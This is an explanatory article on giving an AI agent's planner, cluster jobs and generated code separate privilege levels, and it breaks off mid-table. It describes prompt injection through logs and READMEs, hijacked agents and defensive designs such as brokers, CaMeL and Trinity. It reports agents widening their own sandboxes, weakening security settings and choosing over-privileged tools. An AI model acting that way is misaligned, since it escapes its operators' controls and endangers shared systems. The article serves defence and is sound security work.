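# Separate privilege levels for an AI agent's planner, shared computing and sandboxed code

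## The three parts of an agent workflow and the privileges they hold

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling software tools in a loop, using the result of each action to pick the next. Technical work with an agent usually has three parts: planning, starting large jobs on shared computers, and running code the agent has just written. The agent commonly does all three with the full authority of the person who launched it, so it may read, delete, send or spend whatever that person may. Separate privilege levels instead give each part only some of that authority.

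### One request from start to finish

Suppose a battery researcher asks an agent which of several thousand known compounds might serve as a solid electrolyte. The agent reads a table of the compounds and chooses two hundred candidates. It writes an input file for each one and submits the simulations to a university cluster, where they run overnight. A few fail, so the agent reads their error logs, corrects the input files and resubmits those jobs. Once the output is complete, the agent writes and runs a short script that extracts a conductivity estimate from each result and ranks the candidates. It then reports the ten best to the researcher.

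The example is invented, but working systems resemble it. Li (2026), in *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior*, cites agents that run molecular-dynamics simulations on Polaris, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory. Li also cites guidance published by Aalto University's computing centre for people who use coding agents to write software and manage jobs on its Triton cluster.

The planner, which consists of the language model and the program that runs its loop, decides what to do next. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that passes it context and carries out its tool calls. A tool call is structured output that names a tool and supplies its arguments, such as the job-submission tool and the path of a job script. In many products, one program both runs the loop and executes the calls, which is partly why planning and acting so often share the same privileges.

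*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop. The harness, which the paper calls the agent runtime, assembles a list of messages that begins with standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. It sends the list to the model and appends the reply. If the reply contains a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the result and sends the updated list back to the model. The loop stops when the model signals that it has finished or the harness reaches its step limit.

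The model in this loop only produces text. The harness opens files and submits jobs for it, with whatever permissions the operating system grants to the harness's process. What a planner may do therefore depends on which calls the harness will execute and under whose account.

The loop also puts everything the tools return into the same list as the researcher's instructions. This makes prompt injection possible, in which the model follows text in a file, web page or tool output as if it were an instruction. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) argue in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that agents need the mechanism behind it, because they have to let what they read influence what they do. An agent asked to summarise an entry in a project tracker may find that the entry depends on another, and sensibly summarise both. Tool documentation also has to influence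 the model, or the model could not learn to use the tool. On their account, a harmful injection differs from a useful adjustment in where the new instruction came from and how much it changes the task, and current agents keep poor track of where instructions came from.

The materials agent cannot simply ignore untrusted text. Li observes that an agent that repairs failed jobs must read their logs, because the logs contain the evidence. If text in a log diverts the agent, the researcher's account may still permit every command it then issues. Li calls this a hijacked authorized agent, meaning an agent with valid credentials that injected content has redirected away from its user's task. Li's position paper identifies a gap in existing controls but does not measure how often anyone could exploit it.

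### The cluster

The overnight simulations run on shared compute, a cluster or supercomputer that many people use through a scheduler. Jobs run on the cluster's compute nodes, individual machines that may number from a handful to tens of thousands. Users normally prepare their work on a login node and submit it to the scheduler, rather than logging in to the compute nodes directly. The scheduler, software such as Slurm, decides when and where each job runs and counts the job against the project's allocation, the computing time that the project may use. Input and output are stored on a shared filesystem that both the login nodes and the compute nodes can read and write.

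The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a reference design for such systems in *High-Performance Computing Security* (SP 800-223; Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024). The design divides a cluster into four zones.

| Zone | Main contents | Role in the materials request |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Login nodes, data-transfer nodes, web portals | The agent connects here and submits its jobs |
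| Management | Scheduler, user directory, configuration, system logs | The scheduler queues the jobs and records their use |
| High-performance computing | Compute nodes and the fast network between them | The simulations run here |
| Data storage | Parallel filesystems and archives | Input files, results and error logs stay here |

Only the access zone connects directly to outside networks. Ordinary users can't directly access the management zone's servers. They reach the scheduler through a fixed set of commands or a programming interface, and administrators must pass extra checks to log in. Users have less protection from one another. Guo and colleagues note that often only file permissions and the operating system's enforcement separate them. The nodes that mount the filesystem enforce its access rules, so a rogue machine that managed to mount it would control all the data.

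Performance explains some of this. Fast networks let nodes read each other's memory without going through the operating system's kernel, so the kernel's protections do not apply to that traffic. Users tolerate security measures only to the extent that they do not slow research. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) have since adapted 60 controls from NIST's general security catalogue to clusters, explicitly taking performance into account.

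The zones divide the cluster by function, and file permissions divide it by user. Neither separates one user's programs from each other, which matters when one of those programs is an agent.

### What one account lets each part reach

The agent usually acts under the researcher's credentials, so it has the researcher's access to files and the scheduler. The three parts of the materials request then have roughly the following access.

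- The planner, through its harness on a login node or the researcher's workstation, can read and change every file that the researcher can, in every project the researcher belongs to. It can submit and cancel jobs, spend the allocation, contact outside addresses, and use any keys that the researcher has saved in the home directory.
- The simulation jobs run on other machines but under the same account, with the same shared filesystem. A job for the battery project can therefore read or overwrite the researcher's data from an unrelated one. Whether it can also reach the internet or submit further jobs depends on the site.
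- The analysis script starts as a child process of the harness and by default inherits the harness's permissions. A script that needs two hundred output files can open everything the planner can open, call the scheduler, and often read the key with which the harness pays for its use of the model.

The three lists are nearly the same because the operating system has only one identity to check. In their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder call the entity that a system grants permissions to a "principal" and describe it as the unit of accountability. Here the only principal is the researcher's account, so the scheduler's records will show that account whether the researcher typed a command, the planner chose it or the script issued it.

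### Trust domains, compute domains and privilege tiers

A trust domain is a set of components that hold the same authority, so an attacker who compromises one has compromised them all. A compute domain is a set of machines that an operator manages and allocates as one resource, such as a cluster with its own scheduler. Trust domains and compute domains have different boundaries. A privilege tier is the level of authority that one part of the workflow holds.

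Two machines can belong to one trust domain even if they are separate compute domains with different administrators. If the researcher runs the agent on a workstation that stores a key to the cluster account, and the key works without any further check, anyone who takes over the agent can also use the cluster account. Moving a planner off the cluster therefore protects little if the key moves with it.

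One machine can also hold two trust domains. A login node does so whenever two people are working on it and the operating system keeps each out of the other's private files. Within one person's project, the harness could similarly run the analysis script under a second account that can read only the simulation output. A sandbox can also separate trust domains, because it limits which files, network addresses and system functions a program can reach. These boundaries depend on the layer beneath them. Guo and colleagues warn that on some configurations, administrator rights on one compute node may amount to administrator rights on every system in the cluster. For an attacker who gained those rights, thousands of machines would form a single trust domain.

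In Intel's Trust Domain Extensions, a processor feature, "trust domain" instead means a virtual machine (a software-defined computer that runs inside a physical one) that the hardware isolates from unauthorized access. If an agent's planner and script both ran inside one such machine under one account, they would be protected from outside access but not separated from each other.

### Least privilege and privilege separation

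Under the principle of least privilege, which is much older than AI agents, every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder state the principle in a passage that Levchenko (2017) reproduces in *Principles*, for a university course in computer security. They justify it mainly as a way to limit the damage from accidents and errors. It also reduces interactions between privileged programs and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. For the analysis script, least privilege would mean permission to read the simulation results and write one table.

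Privilege separation is a way of building software to that rule. The programmer splits an application into a small part that holds special privileges and a larger part that does not, and the larger part must send a request whenever it needs a privileged operation. (Saltzer and Schroeder's "separation of privilege" is a different idea: a lock that takes two keys, like a bank's safe-deposit box.)

*Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) applied the method to OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers. An SSH server must prove its identity to each visitor by signing a value with a secret key. In the older design, the process that handled a visitor's connection kept administrator rights throughout, so a programming error anywhere in its code could let a stranger on the network gain those rights.

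The new design uses two processes on one machine. An unprivileged child handles all the network traffic. It runs under an otherwise unused user identity and can access only an empty directory. A privileged process, the monitor, keeps the secret key. When the server has to prove its identity, the child sends the monitor the value to be signed. The monitor checks that its rules allow such a request at this stage of the connection, signs the value and returns the signature. The key never leaves the monitor, and if the child sends a forbidden request, the monitor shuts down. An attacker who takes over the child can therefore request very little from the monitor. An attacker who took over the monitor would control everything, so Provos and colleagues kept its list of permitted requests short.

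After the change, about two thirds of the code, counting outside libraries, ran without special privilege. Provos and colleagues infer that about two thirds of future programming errors would no longer yield extra privileges, an estimate that assumes errors are spread fairly evenly through the code. Earlier flaws in OpenSSH and in a compression library it relied on give firmer support, because the new design would have contained them. Several had let attackers gain administrator rights. To make the change, Provos and colleagues altered about 950 of 44,000 existing lines and added about 3,000. An uncompressed login took 0.774 seconds instead of 0.767, a difference within the variation between runs.

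This design protects only the administrator's authority from the user. Once a visitor has logged in, the child process takes on all of that user's privileges. An agent running under the researcher's account starts with all of the researcher's privileges, so protecting the researcher's other projects from it requires a further split inside the account. The counterpart of the monitor would be a broker, a service that holds credentials and carries out only the requests its rules allow. The broker has to be ordinary software with fixed rules. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if a language model checked requests and refused forbidden ones 99 per cent of the time, attackers could work on the remaining one per cent.

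Existing agents often lack such a split. Pirch and colleagues examined four agents that people run on their own machines and extend with third-party add-ons, including the popular open-source assistant OpenClaw. They found that in all four, the code that checks file access runs at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text. They excluded coding agents, reasoning that the makers of those agents control the environment more tightly, so the finding does not directly apply to the tools researchers use on clusters.

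Least privilege is also harder to apply to an agent than to a login server. The developers of OpenSSH could list every privileged operation in advance because the program does one job. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to comment on an entry in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, and then to summarise it. The first task requires permission to write in one comment box, while the second requires only permission to read, and no developer could have known either task before the user typed it. Similarly, in the materials request, nobody can say which output files the analysis script will need until the planner has chosen the candidates, but it is clear from the start that the work will involve a planner, a batch of cluster jobs and some newly written code.

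## Why the three parts are given different privileges

The planner, the cluster jobs and the newly written code need different amounts of computing and can go wrong in different ways. These two differences largely coincide, so one set of boundaries can account for both.

### Resources and risks in the materials request

A screening campaign on the Aurora supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory shows how much longer simulations can take than the agents' own work. Pham, Tummalapalli and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Orchestration for High-Throughput Materials Screening on a Leadership-Class System*, had agents search a database of metal-organic frameworks, porous crystals that can collect water from air. A planner agent split the request into tasks and passed them to executor agents, which called a tool that launched the simulations. The largest full-length run screened 2,304 materials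 on 256 nodes, with two simulations per material. Each simulation occupied one tile (a section) of a GPU, a processor that performs many calculations in parallel, for 1,600 to 4,400 seconds, so the simulations used at least 2,000 tile-hours in total. The agents' own work, including every call to the language model, added only about 60 to 90 seconds to a run.

These agents ranked the results with ready-made tools, so the campaign had no equivalent of the analysis script. *Sandlock* (2026) presents a sandbox for code of that kind, which it describes as short-lived and frequently run. A single task may run installers, tests and small generated scripts dozens of times a minute.

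The table below gives the profile of each part in the battery example. The last row assumes that each part holds only the credentials listed above it.

| | Planner | Simulations | Analysis script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | A few ordinary cores, plus a model that usually runs elsewhere | GPUs or many cores on compute nodes | One or a few cores |
| Duration | Short bursts, spread over the night | Half an hour to several hours per job | Seconds to minutes |
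| Scale | One process | Two hundred jobs across many nodes | One process, which the planner may rewrite and rerun |
| Untrusted input | Error logs, web pages, package documentation | Input files that the planner wrote | The script's own code, which nobody has read, and the simulation output |
| Credentials needed | Access to the model and permission to request jobs | Permission to use the allocation and the project's files | None beyond read access to the results |
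| Worst loss | A wasted share of the allocation, or a leak of what the planner has read | The project's data and the whole allocation | One wrong results table |

*Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (Zheng, Marthen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much outside material reaches a planner in practice. It reports activity logged on Harvard's research cluster from 7 July to 1 August 2026. About 77 per cent of the people who used agents had one that fetched outside material while running on a login node. Far more of them had agents that cloned code or installed packages (58 per cent) than had agents that searched the web (16 per cent), so a harmful instruction is most likely to arrive in a setup script or a README file.

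Agents also created risks without any injected instruction. Zheng and colleagues saw them open files to every user, turn off certificate checks and widen their own sandboxes when a restriction blocked a task. One agent started a server that was open to the public internet without a password. A planner's risks therefore include its own mistakes.

### The argument in four premises

The case for privilege tiers can be set out as four premises:

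1. The parts need different resources.
2. The parts face different threats.
3. An operator can divide authority along the same lines.
4. The interfaces between the parts can stay narrow, so that each part sends the others only a few kinds of request.

If all four premises hold, an operator can limit the damage from a compromise without much hindering the work. The first makes the parts easy to separate, because they would often run on different machines anyway. The second makes separating them worthwhile, because if every part were equally exposed and equally dangerous, a boundary would still contain some damage, but there would be little reason to draw it in one place rather than another. Without the fourth, an attacker could get anything on the other side of a boundary by asking for it.

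*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) shows how an operator might satisfy the third premise. In its design, the planner writes a complete plan before any tool returns outside text, and may need no tools itself. A separate executor carries out the plan and receives only the tool for its current step. If the plan is to calculate a total and then email it, the executor cannot reach the email tool during the calculation. In the materials request, the planner would likewise propose simulations, a broker would submit them, and the script would read the results but could not reach the scheduler.

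Pham and colleagues' simulation tool illustrates the fourth premise. The executors pass it the details of each simulation, and Parsl, a program that manages large sets of computing tasks, decides where on the allocated nodes to run it, so the agents never handle scheduling. Even with this fixed interface, four of the 25 experiments failed because the model supplied invalid arguments to a tool, and the team had to restart them.

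### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that during one request the chance of compromise is 2 per cent for the planner, 5 per cent for the generated code and 0.1 per cent for the simulation. If all three run under one account, compromising any of them exposes everything the researcher can reach, worth 161 units. If each has its own privilege level, compromising the planner exposes up to 10 units, the generated code 1 and the simulation 160.

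The planner's 10 units are the part of the allocation that a broker lets it spend. The simulation tier can spend them too, so its 160 units already include them, and the whole account holds 161 units rather than 171. The expected loss is each part's chance of compromise multiplied by its loss, summed over the three parts.

| Part | Chance of compromise | Expected loss, one account | Loss with tiers | Expected loss, tiers |
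|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 2% | 3.22 | 10 | 0.20 |
| Generated code | 5% | 8.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Simulation | 0.1% | 0.16 | 160 | 0.16 |
| Total | | 11.4 | | 0.41 |

Tiers reduce the expected loss by about 96 per cent. Most of the reduction comes from the generated code, which is the likeliest part to fail and the one that needs the least authority. Confining that code alone, while the planner and the simulation went on sharing an account, would already bring the total down to about 3.4. (Adding the three chances assumes that at most one part is compromised per request. If the compromises were independent, the one-account figure would be 11.3.)

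The calculation so far assumes that every boundary holds. If one shared flaw opens all the boundaries at once in 20 per cent of compromises, the expected loss becomes 0.8 × 0.41 + 0.2 × 11.4, or 2.6. That is still less than a quarter of the one-account figure, but the shared flaw accounts for almost nine tenths of it. At 3.5 per cent of compromises, the flaw would contribute as much to the expected loss as all the contained compromises. Once the tiers exist, an operator may therefore reduce the expected loss more by removing what they have in common than by adding another tier.

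### Where the premises weaken

Planning takes little of the cluster's computing power only if the model runs on other machines. Pham and colleagues used a model that Argonne hosts on separate servers. According to *ExaServe* (2026), which presents software for running language models on supercomputers, researchers increasingly want the model on the supercomputer itself, close to their data. Its tests used up to 256 Aurora nodes, the same number as the largest materials run. A model on the cluster may compete with the simulations for GPUs. *Design and Operation of a Federated GPU Cluster for Digital Humanities* (2026) describes a cluster where one Slurm scheduler already allocates GPUs to both model servers and users' jobs.

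In that arrangement, the difference in resources largely disappears, but the difference in authority can remain. A model server takes in text and returns text, so it can run on hundreds of nodes without permission to access the researcher's files. Running the model elsewhere can expose the researcher's data. *PlanTwin* (2026) points out that sandboxes govern what an agent can do, but a planner in the cloud commonly still receives raw files and project metadata. A researcher with confidential data may therefore accept running a resource-heavy planner on the cluster to keep the data there.

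The second premise, that the parts face different threats, holds better for where an attack starts than for where it ends up. The planner writes the script and the simulation inputs, and later reads the output of both. Once text in a log has manipulated the planner, the next script may be hostile, so the 2 and 5 per cent in the example are not really independent. Confinement still limits what that script can reach, but it offers less protection against the script's output, which goes back to a planner with more authority than the script.

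*Sandlock* proposes splitting the task further to deal with this, so that the stage that reads untrusted content has no network access and the stage with network access never receives that content. Del Rosario and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in which one model reads the untrusted material and returns only structured data to a second model, which does the planning. The materials agent could use a confined model to read the error logs and report one of a fixed list of failure types. The planner would then lose any details that the list doesn't cover, and a person might have to handle a new kind of failure.

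Authority is harder to divide where one identity system serves every tier. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, note that computing centres often rely on federated identity, in which several services accept one login. At Harvard, agents and people used the same accounts, so Zheng and colleagues had to infer from each process's ancestry whether an agent or a person had issued a command. If the model service, the broker and the cluster all accept the researcher's single sign-on, one stolen session gives access to all three. This is one form of the shared flaw in the calculation, and a flaw in the operating system can be another. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) notes that containers, which package a program with its own view of the system, share the host's kernel, so a single kernel flaw is enough for a program to escape.

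The remedy is to give each tier its own identity. In their review *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) distinguish five holders of authority: the person, the organisation that runs the agent, the main planner, any sub-agents and the tools. In a well-formed system, each passes on no more authority than it received. They also warn of the confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority for a requester who lacks it. A broker would be a confused deputy if it held the researcher's full credentials and could not tell the planner from the script, because it would submit jobs for either.

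A narrow interface protects a system only to the extent that it limits the requests it accepts. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that rules written in terms of clicks and keystrokes break easily, while very general rules are hard to connect to what a program does. Pham and colleagues' tool avoids both problems because each request specifies a run of one known simulation program. A tool that accepted any job script would look just as simple but would allow any program to run.

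A well-designed interface can still pass on a harmful request that its rules permit. Del Rosario and colleagues give the example of a plan to find a company report online, summarise it and email the summary to the chief executive. An attacker who controls the web page cannot add a step to the plan, but the email may still contain the attacker's text. On a cluster, a hijacked authorized agent could request two hundred valid simulations of useless compounds. Li observes that quotas would not reveal that a poisoned file had prompted the requests.

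Standard tool interfaces do not settle this either. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, a tool's description explains what it does and how to call it but does not establish that a particular call is authorized or safe. Surapani and colleagues list limits on the combined effect of many permitted actions among the main unresolved gaps. Computing time is easier to limit than information. A broker can add up a project's hours and refuse the next job once the project reaches its cap, but several harmless-looking disclosures may together reveal an unpublished result.

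### Untrusted code that needs many GPUs

Suppose the researcher now wants a faster substitute for the simulations and asks the agent to write and train a neural network on 64 GPUs. The code is new and nobody has read it, which suggests running it in the sandbox, but it needs the cluster's computing power. Running it in the simulation tier would add a 5 per cent chance of losing 160 units, or 8 units of expected loss. The total in the example would rise from 0.41 to about 8.4, most of the way back to the single account's total.

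Sandboxed code can use a GPU on a small scale. *ReproBAIT* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build biological AI tools, gave each attempt one GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory and limited its network access to an allowlist for installing packages. It kept the test answers and scoring code in a separate environment, and stopped the agent's processes before scoring began. But even one GPU can affect the choice of sandbox. *Steerability via constraints* (2026) describes a developer's set-up that uses a virtual machine for full isolation but containers for GPU work, because connecting the GPU to the virtual machine was too troublesome. Training across many nodes also depends on the fast network, whose traffic bypasses the kernel protections that such sandboxes rely on.

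The operator's main options are to test the code at small scale first, run it on dedicated nodes, require a person to review it, or refuse to run it. Testing and review lower the chance that bad code reaches the large run, and dedicated nodes can reduce the loss if it does.

*ATTUNE* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured what short tests can catch. ATTUNE is an Amazon system in which an agent adjusts the settings of a language-model training job to make it run faster. In one set of experiments, the agent worked in a sandbox and could reach 64 or 128 GPUs only through a broker. Each test of candidate settings ran for 14 training steps. Scripts outside the agent refused settings known to change what the model learns. They also rejected candidate settings if the model's error at the first step differed by more than 5 per cent from its error under the original settings. The scripts deducted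 each job's GPU-hours from a budget and blocked any launch that would exceed the remainder.

Fan and colleagues then tried these checks on runs whose correct verdict they knew. The checks passed all 460 legitimate runs. They caught all 29 faulty settings and all five code faults that distorted the model's calculations at the first step, but missed all nine faults in the code that updates the model. Errors at later steps did not reveal those faults either. This gap is a fairly minor problem for ATTUNE because its agent changes settings but not the training code. An agent that writes its own training code could introduce the kinds of faults that the checks missed, and malicious code might do nothing harmful during a test.

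Some faults also appear only on a large machine. One defect on Fan and colleagues' list arises when the software divides a model into 32 successive stages, which a test on one GPU would not do. Tests at realistic scale use a lot of computing time. A single baseline trial of one model on 128 GPUs used about 63 GPU-hours. Clusters may speed up such trials by giving short jobs priority, but Zheng and colleagues warn that an agent could then split a full run into short jobs that save their progress. A site that favours trials would have to cap their total time as well as the length of each one.

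Dedicated nodes keep other people's programs off the machines where the code runs. *LLload* (2024) reports that the Lincoln Laboratory Supercomputing Center at MIT allocates whole nodes to one user at a time. After it switched to this policy, the cluster took some time to regain its earlier efficiency, and staff had to update several tools. Whole-node allocation mainly separates users' processes and accelerators, such as GPUs. *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (2024) lists other places where users need to be kept apart, including the scheduler, filesystems, networks, web applications and containers. Whole-node allocation also doesn't separate one researcher's programs from each other, so the training code would still need its own account, a copy of only the data it uses, and a spending cap. If those measures cut the possible loss from 160 units to 20, the expected loss from the code would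 fall from 8 to 1.

A person cannot realistically review every trial. In Harvard's logs, agents submitted a revised job a median of 16 minutes after the previous one, and they continued through nights and weekends. One review before the large run is more practical, especially if the reviewer receives the final code, the test results and a list of what the automatic checks could not classify. ATTUNE produces such a list for its settings. How many of the nine missed faults a reviewer would find is unknown.

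Refusal removes the risk but also loses the result. Zheng and colleagues doubt that a general ban on agents would work, because agents use the same commands as people, and users who ran agents already accounted for 43 per cent of GPU-hours on their cluster. A narrower refusal is easier to enforce, such as having the broker decline to run unreviewed code on more than a set number of GPUs.

The first three options work best together, starting with small tests in a sandbox, followed by one review and then the large run on dedicated nodes under a separate account. The separate account matters most, because without it the possible loss stays at 160 units, and testing and review would have to stop 97.5 per cent of compromises to bring the expected loss from this code down to the planner's 0.2. Short tests like ATTUNE's give no assurance of stopping that many in newly written training code, so a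 site that cannot provide the account has good reason to refuse the large run.

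## How much authority the planner should have

A planner that submits cluster jobs often learns what to submit from text that a stranger could have written. To make this safe, researchers have proposed either letting the planner read untrusted material but giving it little power to act, or letting it direct the tools but never showing it the untrusted material.

### Two opposite designs

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, propose a low-privilege planner. Their architecture, Trinity, treats the language model as an untrusted component. The planner reads documents, web pages and emails and proposes actions, but it cannot run privileged tools. A separate worker holds those privileges and acts only through a broker called the Command Gate. The worker never receives the raw documents, only labelled summaries or fields drawn from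 them.

The planner first picks an action from a finite list and fills in its parameters, each of which has a fixed type. The gate then computes a function σ(action, parameters, context), which returns "allow" or "deny". The context includes the user's identity, the session and the labels on the data. If σ returns "allow", a small adapter program turns the action into a real tool call. Bhattarai and Vu state as a theorem that no output of the model can trigger an action that is missing from the list or that σ denies. The theorem requires σ to be deterministic, to contain no language model and to check every action. It follows almost directly from those conditions, so the protection depends on whether a site can meet them and write good rules.

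The argument against trusting the model is that an attacker can imitate any wording or marking the model has learned to treat as a sign of authority. If so, training may make attacks succeed less often, but it cannot guarantee that none will.

The programmer Simon Willison described the opposite arrangement, the dual-model pattern, in 2023. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software passes results between them, and the privileged model refers to the quarantined model's output by a variable name without reading what the variable contains.

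In this pattern, as in Del Rosario and colleagues' design, untrusted text cannot add a step, but it can change a value that a step uses, such as an email address. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) addresses this gap with a system called CaMeL. Its privileged model writes the plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks those records against a security policy.

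### One request in both designs

Suppose the battery researcher types "read this report and submit the simulation it recommends", and someone has planted an instruction in the report. This scenario adds job submission to Trinity's worked example, a research assistant with tools for retrieval, email and memory.

In Trinity, the planner reads the report, including the planted instruction, and may propose whatever the attacker wants. The gate checks each proposal against its rules. In CaMeL, the privileged model writes a three-step program before any component opens the report. The program reads the report, has the quarantined model extract a compound, a temperature and a number of nodes, and submits one simulation with those values.

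| What the planted text attempts | Trinity | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Email a saved key to a stranger | The planner may propose it, but the gate denies it | The program has no email step |
| Submit a second job | Works if the rules and quota allow it | The program has only one submission |
| Replace the recommended compound | Works if the rules permit the compound | Works unless the policy refuses values from the report |
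| Ask for a thousand nodes | The gate denies it if the rules set a cap | The interpreter denies it if the policy sets a cap |
| Give the researcher a false summary | Works | Works |

CaMeL stops the second job without needing a rule against it, but Trinity handles unexpected content in a report better. For example, if the report recommends relaxing the crystal structure before estimating conductivity, Trinity's planner can propose both jobs, whereas CaMeL's program would submit one and stop.

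Neither design can reliably protect the choice of compound, because the researcher let the report determine it. Software cannot tell the author's recommendation from a planted one unless it has something else to compare it with. An operator can limit the damage by accepting only compounds from the project's own table and capping the nodes per job. Diamond Agent, which separates the planner from a supercomputer, also uses typed requests like these.

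### Authority that depends on what a component has read

Trinity and CaMeL both separate reading the report from acting. Trinity's planner and CaMeL's quarantined model read the report but cannot act on their own, while the components that act, Trinity's worker and CaMeL's interpreter, take no instructions from it. The designs differ in that CaMeL makes its plan before reading the report and Trinity makes its plan afterwards.

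Surapani and colleagues express the rule with two graphs, one recording who delegated authority to whom and the other recording where each piece of content came from. A check at the time of a tool call should use both graphs to determine whether the caller holds the authority and whether the content that prompted the call is entitled to use it. An authorized agent that has been hijacked would pass the first test but could fail the second.

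Under Meta's Agents Rule of Two (2025), an agent should not have all three of untrusted input, sensitive data and the ability to change things or communicate externally in the same session. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes software that would enforce this rule. Each permission carries properties such as "untrusted input", which stay with the session after the permission expires because what the agent read is still in its context. Sub-agents inherit these properties, and only discarding the agent's context, including its memory and caches, clears them.

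Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa also propose putting a price on authority, in a design they present for others to test. The price of further authority is multiplied by 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the largest share of any forbidden combination that the session already has. The multiplier is 1.5 if the session has one of the three properties and 3 if it has two. The software refuses to grant the third. The planner can see the prices and give back authority it no longer needs.

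Under one of Trinity's example rules, the gate denies access to confidential resources if the most recent input is untrusted, unless the user confirms. Read literally, the rule stops applying as soon as a trusted message arrives, even though the untrusted input is still in the planner's context. Tracking whether the planner has read untrusted input at any point in the session would close that gap. Asking the user to confirm is also a weak safeguard. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite Anthropic's report that users of its coding agent approved 93 per cent of permission prompts.

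For the materials request, an operator could use both designs at different times. A privileged planner could choose the two hundred candidates from the project's table before any outside content enters its context. When some jobs fail, a fresh planner with low privilege could read the logs and propose corrections. The broker would accept only changes to the settings of jobs already in the plan.

### Making the plan before reading

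CaMeL is a plan-then-execute design, as is the design by Del Rosario and colleagues that gives an executor only the tool for its current step. Plan-then-execute designs all fix the plan early, but the planner must know which tools exist, and a third party may have written the tools' descriptions. *ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates attacks on IsolateGPT, an earlier system that runs each app in isolation. A malicious app's description alone could manipulate IsolateGPT's planning, and malicious output from an app could disrupt or hijack execution. Another earlier system, f-Secure, kept untrusted data away from its planner but trusted the descriptions.

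ACE, short for Abstract-Concrete-Execute, divides the work into three phases:

1. The model writes an abstract plan from the user's request alone. For the simulation request, this might be "read a document, extract the settings, run a simulation", with no tool named.
2. The system matches each step to an installed tool, which produces the concrete plan. Before anything runs, it checks the plan against the user's rules about which information may flow where, and rejects a plan that breaks them.
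3. Isolated workers carry out the steps, with barriers that keep one tool from reaching another's data or abilities.

A good description might still get a malicious simulation tool chosen for the third step. But the tool could not add a step, and the check in the second phase would limit which data it received. Li, Mallick and colleagues report that ACE blocked every attack in InjecAgent, a benchmark of injections that reach an agent through its tools, as well as their own new attacks.

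CaMeL's published results come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues released in 2024. It contains 97 tasks in settings such as email, banking and travel, and 629 security tests. CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks under its security guarantee, compared with 84 per cent for an agent without the defence. In the median task, CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes). The guarantee covers attacks that change which tools run or where data goes, but not a planted sentence that only makes a summary false.

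ACE's result on InjecAgent can't be compared with these figures, because the two benchmarks use different tasks and attacks. Bhattarai and Vu report no measurements for Trinity, but they set targets for it, including no forbidden actions, a loss of less than 10 per cent in task success and a median delay of less than 50 milliseconds per authorization. CaMeL's loss of seven percentage points would meet the target for task success. Neither benchmark involves a night of failing cluster jobs, where a plan made in advance would probably need revising more often than in an office task.

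### Planners that choose too much authority

An agent can also use more authority than it needs when nobody is attacking it. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offered six tools, three ordinary and three with broader powers, and any one of them could complete the task. To change one employee's manager, for example, the agent could file a standard personnel form or write directly to the employee database. Two language models judged whether each tool was sufficient, and human reviewers then audited the scenarios.

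The ordinary tools returned temporary errors, such as a lost connection, and the agent had five turns to retry, switch tools or stop. Yang and colleagues counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before it had tried all the ordinary ones. Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30 per cent of scenarios. The rate was 64.9 per cent for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Later papers, including *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, repeat the six-of-eleven figure from this study.

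Agents mostly chose over-privileged tools after an error. Of GPT-5.2's 53 over-privileged choices, five came at the outset, 13 after it had tried one ordinary tool and 35 after it had tried two. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) also ran a follow-up in which three small models went through all 544 scenarios with no errors occurring. Qwen3-8B then used a powerful tool in 8.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with an over-privileged rate of 56.6 per cent when errors occurred. The 30 per cent figure therefore describes how agents behave when they run into errors, rather than in routine use.

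The original measure also misses some unnecessary uses of powerful tools. It does not count uses that come after each ordinary tool has failed once, although in the follow-up a second call to any ordinary tool would have succeeded. Kimi K2.5 scored 18 per cent on the original measure but used a powerful tool at some point in 87.3 per cent of scenarios. Five of the eight models in the follow-up used one in more than 60 per cent of scenarios.

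Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues then tried two simple remedies. They labeled every tool with its privilege class and a cost from 1 to 10, and they added an instruction to prefer the least privilege and to retry at the same level after a failure. The table gives their results for Qwen3.5-397B, the model for which combining the remedies most increased the share of tasks completed without a powerful tool.

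| Condition | Powerful tool used too early | Powerful tool used at any point | Task completed without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
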